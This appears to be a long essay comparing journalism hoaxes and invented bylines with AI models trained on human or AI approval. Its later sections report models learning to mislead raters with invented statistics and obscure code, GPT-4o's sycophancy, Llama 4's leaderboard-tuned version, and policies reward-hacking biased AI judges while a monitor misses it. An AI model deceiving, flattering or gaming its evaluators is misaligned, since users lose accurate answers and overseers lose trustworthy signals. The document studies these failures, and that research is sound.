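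In May 2023 *The Irish Times* published a column that called Irish women's use of fake tan problematic. The supposed author was Adriana Acosta-Cortez, a 29-year-old health worker from Ecuador, according to ITV News' *Irish Times apology over apparent artificial intelligence composed article* (2023). Ruadhán Mac Cormaic wrote in The Irish Times' *A message from the Editor* (2023) that she had accepted edits over several days and supplied personal anecdotes and links to research, all of which the staff took in good faith. He admitted to "a gap in our pre-publication procedures" and said the paper would keep making space for writers from under-represented communities.

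The hoaxer told *The Guardian*, which Gizmodo quotes, that GPT-4 had written about 80% of the column. The hoaxer wanted to amuse friends and stir up the debate about identity, and thought the apology avoided the real issue, that the paper had published an extreme left-wing piece to get clicks. An editor could have wanted the column both for clicks and for a new voice. The author's photo was AI-generated, and a few of the Middle East commentators' photos seem to have been too. Professor Alan Smeaton told Irish radio that the photo was the giveaway and that nobody can reliably detect fake text (Insight Centre's *Prof Alan Smeaton talks to RTE about the Irish Times ‘fake tan’* (2023)).

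In November 2024, James Lindsay, one of the grievance studies hoaxers, targeted *American Reformer*, an online magazine of the Christian right. He took the preamble and almost six pages of *The Communist Manifesto* and replaced the bourgeoisie with liberals and the "post-war liberal consensus", and the workers with a "New Christian Right". He had found both phrases in the magazine's articles. He shortened and polished the text, then sent it from a throwaway email account under the name Marcus Carlson. The magazine published it a few days later with minimal edits.

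According to Religion News Service's *How an atheist hoaxer got Christian nationalists to publish Karl Marx*, some readers suspected plagiarism within days. The editors kept the essay online under Lindsay's name, promised stricter screening and noted that, as an atheist, he was not eligible to write for them.

Lindsay documented this hoax better than the *Mein Kampf* paper, in which Cole could find hardly any of Hitler's text. He posted the two versions side by side, and some of Marx's phrases survive intact. He argued, less convincingly, that the magazine's movement must be "woke" because it complains about liberals the way Marx complained about the bourgeoisie. But many political movements complain about a powerful enemy, and Lindsay had changed who the enemy was. He conceded that the editors had accepted "a modified version that flatters their sensibilities".

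The Carlson essay is a better test in one respect, because Carlson was a complete unknown and the essay had to appeal to the editors by itself. Carter and Acosta-Cortez had identities that made their opinions more valuable to an editor, much as Sokal's profession did. None of the three hoaxers sent a comparison version, and neither did Sokal.

### The writers nobody hears about

Lindsay revealed his hoax himself, and the other two hoaxers talked to reporters after readers had recognized their articles as hoaxes. Carter's creator had planned to fool more right-wing sites before exposing them all, but he gave himself away by opening a Twitter account full of left-wing jokes. The people behind Badani and Blanchard had good reason to stay quiet.

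The known cases are therefore a poor sample of all cases. Suppose that in one year 10 people plant articles to make a point and 100 do it for money. If all 10 confess and editors catch 5 of the others, two-thirds of the 15 known cases will be demonstrations, even though demonstrations were only 9% of the total. The real numbers are unknown and may be much more or less lopsided.

The fabricators who get caught are also likely to be the careless ones, such as a writer who invents a town. One who used a real town, kept her story consistent and had an ordinary bank account might still be publishing undetected.

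Some unresolved cases from 2026 suggest how much the record could be missing. Press Gazette had raised questions about four finance journalists who had published more than 1,000 articles between them, and three months later none had come forward to prove they existed. In September, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) added four more, who had appeared in outlets such as *Forbes* and *Entrepreneur*. They had a history of favorable stories about cryptocurrency launches, and none of the publications that Press Gazette asked could verify their credentials. *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some seemed to have links to public relations agencies, but two agencies deny employing them. All eight may be real people using pen names. If they aren't, the first four alone published more than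 ten times as many articles as the Badani network.

Sometimes the publisher invents the writers. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes a company that ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas and admitted in 2026 that the personas were not real people. The company deceived only its readers, since there was no outside submitter and no editor to fool.

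### More pitches for the same editors

Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine *Undark*, writes in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* that editors' inboxes are "absolutely inundated" with AI text. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, a desk head at a British tabloid describes "a blizzard" of AI pitches. Journalists' sources are affected too. Waugh reported in July 2026, in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, that three more widely published experts promoted by the PR industry appeared not to exist. These are impressions and individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted the pitches.

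An editor who receives 5 fake pitches a month and spots 90% of them will miss one every two months on average. If the number rises to 200 and the editor still spots 90%, 20 a month will get through. To miss only one every two months again, the editor would have to spot 399 out of every 400.

A language model also lets a submitter tailor a pitch to each magazine with almost no extra work. Bohannon reached 304 journals by sending them all versions of one template, while the grievance studies hoaxers tailored their papers and wrote 20 in ten months. The anonymous editor who rejected Blanchard said that the more sophisticated AI pitches are often specific to the magazine. When the same editor pointed out factual errors in another writer's 3,000-word article, the writer sent a new draft about three hours later.

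Checking has not become easier to the same degree. The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, looked into a writer who had sent it three suspicious pitches. Only three of the ten works in his online portfolio linked to articles on media sites, his biography changed from one site to another, and his phone number was a row of zeros. *Undark* spent much longer on an elaborate pitch about low-scoring recruits in the Vietnam War. That writer avoided a video meeting but eventually agreed to a voice call, which showed that she did not know the material in her own pitch.

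Since 2025 *Undark* has made freelancers tick a box confirming they have read its policy, which bans AI-generated text in pitches as well as drafts. Zeller writes that this "hasn't mattered". Unlike the phone call, the box doesn't require an impostor to know anything.

An impostor may also use the name and record of a real writer. In June 2026 the magazine *Science* published an article on how the heartbeat affects the brain by someone posing as Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist, and using her past work. The editors and the people interviewed had dealt with the impostor only by email. An AI detector later flagged the pitch and the first draft. The detectors that *Wired* tried in 2025 had not flagged the text they were given, perhaps because the tools have since improved or because *Wired* tested an edited text.

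The article was accurate, so a fact-check would have found nothing wrong, and a search for the author would have turned up a real journalist with a long record. The impostor failed because editors at several magazines asked the real Williams about strange emails in her name, and she posted a public warning, which an editor at *Science* saw in September. *Undark* had also received a pitch from the impostor and turned it down only because the idea didn't suit the magazine.

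Brendan Maher, the features editor of *Nature*, was among those who alerted Williams. He said he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him, which hurts people at the start of their careers. Mistrusting newcomers would not have stopped this impostor, who used the name of someone editors already trusted.

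## AI models shaped by human approval

An editor who doubts a freelancer can ask for a phone call or a document, but people who rate an AI model's answers usually see only the answers. Their ratings can mislead because they lacked the time or knowledge to check the answers, or because nobody asked them about the quality that mattered. These problems need different remedies, since more time won't help a rater who is asked only which answer they like.

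### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or just better at convincing people it has done it. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could measure both effects.

In the reading task, each question had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), or very roughly 3,700 words, and two possible answers. The policy picked an answer and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The raters could see the passage, but at 250 words a minute they had time to read only about a fifth of it, even if they ignored the policy's argument. They had a reason to try, because they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

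In the programming task, the policy wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of their tests, which averaged 34 per puzzle.

The researchers trained policies in three ways. For the reading task, they used one reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and another built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, they observed that raters wrote only 2.4 tests on average, all of them simple, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's.

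In the table, approval is the share of outputs that raters considered correct. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
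| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and with the Chatbot Arena reward model it fell by 1.8 points. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the earlier ones.

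The model had made up evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or had nothing to do with the answer. After training, it invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant. It also stuck to one answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one and finished by defending the other. Its wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote, and they were harder to read. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests, but it put a key step in a separate function where a rater could easily see the mistake. The trained model's program passed 27% and looked fine to the rater.

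These raters were asked whether the output was correct, which was the right question. In the reading task they mainly lacked time, since the people who set the official answers used the same passages without a time limit. The programming raters may also have lacked knowledge. They could all write Python, but a few more easy tests won't reveal a failure the rater hasn't thought of.

### Stories with most of the text missing

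Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment but came to doubt it, as they explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). When they re-ran the reading task, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable.

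The reward model had even less information, because it saw none of the passage. Like the toy evaluator that cannot detect substance at all, it could only reward an argument for sounding good. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model would not have rewarded it for doing so.

The three critics then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but something else in the setup must also have contributed to the slight decline in the original experiment.

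The researchers found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where training had cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions. Training also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy towards the dense code that confused raters. They didn't retrain a model on that task, test the other reading reward model, or repeat the study with human raters.

According to ICLR Blogposts, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because people who rate AI answers often can't check a long source either. This is true of many raters, but the paper presented its method as standard practice and never mentioned the missing text. Also, a developer who discovered that a model was being trained on unanswerable questions would normally fix the problem.

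The increases in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are still evidence about the raters, who had the whole passage and accepted more wrong answers from a policy trained to score well on a reward model that didn't have it. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when these models were wrong, they misled raters far less often. The critics don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say that models in real products have already become misleading because of feedback from users rather than paid raters.

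### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, whose votes Wen and colleagues used, was called LMArena in 2025. A visitor types in a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits ratings to the votes with the formula that reward models use, but on a scale like that of chess ratings, where one point of reward corresponds to about 174 rating points. It then ranks the models by rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared.

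A model's rating doesn't depend on why people voted as they did. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but 30% of voters pick the livelier answer without checking anything, and the other 70% split evenly. The model with the livelier answers gets 65% of the votes, so its rating is about 108 points higher.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed they could download the version on the leaderboard, but when they tried the download, they noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

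LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, with the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that it was hard to find an answer that didn't begin by praising the question.

The site also added the public version to the leaderboard. AI News reports that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in Sokal's hoax, since the same voters judged two versions of one product. But the versions may have differed in more than style, so emoji and compliments may not explain the whole drop.

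Meta had partly disclosed the difference. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the entry's name included the word "Experimental" and that the rules did not expressly forbid customized models. But Meta did not say that the result didn't apply to the model people could download. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then updated its policies to prevent the same confusion in future.

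Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the leaderboard is for. If it measures which chatbot people enjoy, the experimental version's friendliness was part of the quality being measured. If people read it as a ranking of general ability, as companies encourage them to when they advertise their scores, then friendliness is a taste in the sense used here. Length is harder to classify because a longer answer may contain more useful information or just more words.

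The voters had no time limit, although Wen and colleagues note that people giving this kind of feedback often spend about a minute on it. Some voters lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, since people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. More time and expertise would not have solved the main problem, which was that voters decided for themselves what made an answer better and could not tell from two answers that Meta was offering the public a different model from the one they were judging.

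### The GPT-4o update

Later that month OpenAI made a similar mistake with its own users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. ChatGPT began to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring an older version on Monday.

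OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure in unusual detail. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

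A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even when every signal is useful. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 6 points and a flattering one 4, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 7. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores 5.6 and the flattering one 4.6. If it has 50%, the frank answer scores 5.0 and the flattering one 5.5. Training encourages flattery instead of frankness once the main signal's weight drops below 60%, so a modest change in the weights can have a large effect on behavior.

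The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the offline tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small share of users then tried the new version in an A/B test and liked it. OpenAI judged the A/B test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people used the product. Since the thumbs ratings had also helped train the model, the test largely confirmed that training had worked and did not independently check whether users' approval was a good guide.

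Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Former and current employees remember a clearer warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI relied on favorable metrics despite unfavorable impressions of the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

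Users in the trial liked a model that many people complained about within days, which is a little puzzling. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, and a compliment that is pleasant once may be grating by the tenth time. The people who complained were also not a random sample. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and the trial had found that people were more likely to come back to the new version daily.

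Users who pressed the thumbs-up button had plenty of time to judge a reply, but the question they were answering was whether they liked it. Some would not have known whether the reply was right, for instance when they asked about their own business plans, but the person with the soggy cereal café obviously did. So the main fault was the question. The expert testers had the time, the knowledge and roughly the right question, but they didn't have the authority to stop the launch.

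OpenAI promised to start treating problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

The rollback did not get rid of the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for many of these cases.

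In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had given users' taste for validation less weight in training, but it still had commercial reasons to care what users liked.

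### Whether approval is to blame

Researchers usually explain sycophancy as the result of training on human approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 13 saved versions of small open models, from before any chatbot training to the final release. The study used multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly each model favored its own answer.

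A model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the suggestion's effect is at least as large as the original answer's lead. For example, a suggestion worth 2 units changes the model's answer if the right answer leads by 1 unit, but not if it leads by 3. A chatbot that rarely switches may therefore just have more confidence in its original answers, while giving the user's opinion as much weight as any other chatbot does.

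After separating the two quantities, the researchers found that models deferred to a claim in the question before they had any chatbot training. A claim from a professor influenced them more than one from an unreliable source, presumably because they had learned from ordinary text whom people believe. But when a user replied that an answer didn't seem right, without offering a reason or an alternative, models without chatbot training mostly kept their answer, while every trained version dropped it more often.

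Some of these trained versions had only learned to imitate example answers and had not yet been trained on preferences, so approval can't be the only direct cause, at least in models of this size. It might still have had an indirect effect, because developers often take the example answers from older chatbots that were trained on people's preferences.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Sycophancy is still common. In November 2026, Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). With no special instructions, the model agreed with the user's stated view on questions about language research 71.7% of the time. When told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, it agreed 54.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected on agree-or-disagree questions if it ignored the user's view.

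Agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, so the other test is more telling. In it, the model answered factual questions and then had its answers repeatedly challenged. By the end, 59.6% of the default model's answers were correct, compared with 81.9% when the model was told to be accurate. Only the instructions differed, so the default model often gave up answers it could have defended.

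The largest comparison across companies appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), reports that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues gave 11 models requests for personal advice. Human respondents said the person asking had acted rightly 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. Some English-language reports have "49% more often" instead, a much smaller gap. Lee's reading fits the other published figures better, since the most agreeable model, one of Meta's, affirmed users 94% of the time, 55 points above the human average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 online posts whose writer most human readers thought was at fault.

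*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that three Chinese models also gave wrong answers that matched users' mistaken beliefs. Letting the models reason before answering made them less likely to retreat from a correct answer into uncertainty, but more likely to move from uncertainty to the user's wrong belief. An explicit instruction against sycophancy improved the results of one model, Qwen, by up to 7.2 percentage points.

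Users would still be poor judges of the problem. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the default, although it held on to correct answers best. A developer who trained the model on those ratings would remove that accuracy. Versions told to flatter were rated no higher than the default, which may mean that the default already flatters people about as much as they like. With around 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a small difference.

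An experiment by Hall and Hart supports the same conclusion. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), reports that 438 people talked about a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or an ordinary one. Those who got the affirming chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, but those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more and explained their own thinking at greater length. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the affirming one. Hall and Hart found this conflict because they asked about both enjoyment and learning, while a thumbs-up button records only one rating.

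The effect of flattery seems to depend on the task. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the final drafts were about equally good whichever version of the model they used. In the *Science* experiments, which had 2,405 participants, people who talked to a sycophantic model about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that model more.

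Developers can reduce sycophancy, but they may overcorrect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, the company's term for answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A test that measured only flattery would have shown only the improvement.

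## Automated judges with known biases

An automated judge's biases are easier to study than a person's because researchers can have it score as many answers as they like and can even introduce a bias on purpose.

### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred their smaller model's summaries 61% of the time over those the original posters wrote.

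The researchers also tested how far they could optimize against a reward model. They trained a range of policies against an early version, varying the penalty for straying from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed the policy to optimize more heavily for the score. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more.

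A heavily trained policy wrote bizarre summaries. One man had posted that he wanted to learn gymnastics, and his summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight published samples contain three question marks in a row and the word "pls", mostly in a closing plea for help.

Pleas for help may have started out as a reasonable feature to reward, since many Reddit posts ask for advice. In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. A small reward model preferred the version with the question about 66% of the time, while a larger one preferred it only about a quarter of the time.

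Human comparisons are too expensive for tracing such a curve precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these pairs. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

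They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself never changes. Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The gold score followed a slightly different curve for each:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

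Here $R$ is the average gold score, set to 0 for the starting policy, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much quality the optimization gains at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly those gains shrink. The researchers fitted both coefficients to the data separately for each method.

The distance $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting policy. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. To calculate the divergence, one takes the answers that the optimized policy gives, works out how many times likelier each has become, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. For best-of-n there is a shortcut:

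$$d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ is 1 and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ is 0.25, values made up for illustration. Quality then peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$ and falls to $3 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 3) = 0.75$ at $d = 3$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| 147 | about 2 | about 1.00 |
| 22,000 | about 3 | about 0.75 |

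Picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 is no better than picking it from six, although the larger set produces a higher top score.

The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$. With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.5$, quality peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and is still 0.98 when $d$ is 5. Distances aren't directly comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement.

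Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to 60,000. The formula describes averages, and results for single questions are less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top choice from ten answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, the top choice was one about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore has odd biases of its own, which an experiment can't detect if it treats the gold scores as the truth.

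Random error in the proxy would not explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of a high-scoring answer's lead then comes from noise, so an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is 1 point better than the mean, and one that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest.

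Something else has to go wrong for quality to fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute this mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The three honest authors and the fourth who writes nothing but style follow the same pattern. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A policy five times as large gained less from the optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

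*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimization as "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. Developers can still stop a training run before the peak if they know where it is.

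### Judges with planted tastes

Many developers now use an AI judge that grades answers against a rubric. Such a judge may have several tastes at once, and the developer has no gold score to compare it with. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around both problems by adding one known taste to an ordinary judge. In their setup, one judge grades the answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looks only for a particular kind of bait. The policy's reward is

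$$\text{proxy score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the bait and 0 if it doesn't. A poor answer with a clean score of 0.4 can thus match an honest answer worth 0.9. The policy is rewarded only on the total, but the researchers can follow the clean score separately and see when the two diverge.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers trained the policy on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. They tried four judge biases on each set.

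- **Wording:** the judge favored particular words, such as "empower" on the instruction tasks and closing phrases with "feel free" on the medical ones.
- **Tone:** it favored blessings and other warm, reassuring phrases.
- **Self-praise:** it favored answers that commended themselves, for instance in a postscript about how well they met the request.
- **Format:** it favored a fixed structure, which on the instruction tasks meant three parts.

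The researchers counted exploitation as having begun once the proxy score was clearly above the clean score on average and the bait was common among the top-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and reported the most frequent result. The last column of the table gives the trained policy's score on a separate test of instruction following, or on HealthBench for the medical tasks.

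| Tasks | Taste | Exploitation begins | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Wording | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Tone | Not observed | – |
| Medical | Tone | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Wording | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Medical | Format | Not observed | – |

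Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on medicine. Training on the clean score alone raised these to 33.3 and 47.4. All three exploited instruction runs and the medical self-praise run left the policy worse than it started, as Laidlaw and colleagues require for reward hacking. The other two medical runs ended slightly above the starting score but below the clean-trained score, so they count as reward hacking only under the looser definition.

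Another AI judge might not have detected the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising instruction policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. The researchers suspect that the bait also happened to raise the policy's score with that judge.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. In the medical run whose judge favored certain wording, the share of answers containing the bait rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. But in the format run, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

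The researchers think the format spread slowly because it is hard for a model this small to produce. They directly asked Qwen3-4B for each kind of bait 300 times and had the biased judge check the results. The model succeeded 100% of the time with wording, 98.7% with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. Al-Gharbi similarly argued that the grievance studies hoaxers failed at sociology journals because they had never learned to write like sociologists.

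The policy had not reached the limit of its ability, however. By then it used the format in about 30% of its answers, less than half the rate it managed on request. So if difficulty is the explanation, it slowed the learning rather than only capping it. Failed attempts earn no bonus, so difficulty could slow learning by leaving fewer successes to reinforce. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference to the speed, which suggests that the size of the bonus was not the obstacle. But this was the only format the policy exploited, and something else about it could be responsible.

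The experiment is simpler than real training in ways that probably matter. A real judge's biases are unlikely to take the form of a fixed bonus worth half the scale, and a larger policy might handle the format easily. The clean judge may also have biases that nobody planted. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its scores by hand, and their own scores were close to the judge's, differing by 0.095 on average.

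Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could use the training records to find when the exploitation began, without knowing about the bias planted in the judge. Their best agent compared answers from early and late in training and came within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read samples from one step at a time, detected nothing in three of the six exploited runs. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal until the reader sees that most of the others end the same way. The editors who published the invented Middle East analysts had the same difficulty.

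### Which tastes a policy finds first

A policy can only learn that bait works by producing some. In the planted-taste experiment, the policy found a taste sooner if the bait already tended to appear in successful answers. The researchers measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, where a value below 1 means the bait was more common in failures. The ratio was about 1 for the tastes the policy found within 120 steps, 0.86 for format, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for self-praise.

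This makes sense, because training that rewards good answers also makes whatever usually accompanies them more common. Six runs are not much evidence, though, and some of the ratios are shaky. The ratio for format is 1.01 over the first 30 steps alone. The odds ratio also leaves out the bait's overall frequency, which the researchers suggest explains why the policy never found two of the tastes.

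Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put that frequency at the center of their prediction. They trained a small policy on math problems against AI judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of bait they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect in a training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

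$N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the bait, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. Bait that makes up 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. Bait that makes up 1% and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should find the first kind sooner even though the judge accepts the second kind more often.

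In the main experiment, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The first bait to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. Exposure predicted later changes less well. Once one bait appeared in most answers, another that the judge accepted more often could replace it.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved about 17% of the time. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, an accepted piece of bait is often the only success in its group, so it is reinforced strongly. When several honest answers also succeed, as happens on easy problems, the bait scores only slightly above average and is reinforced weakly.

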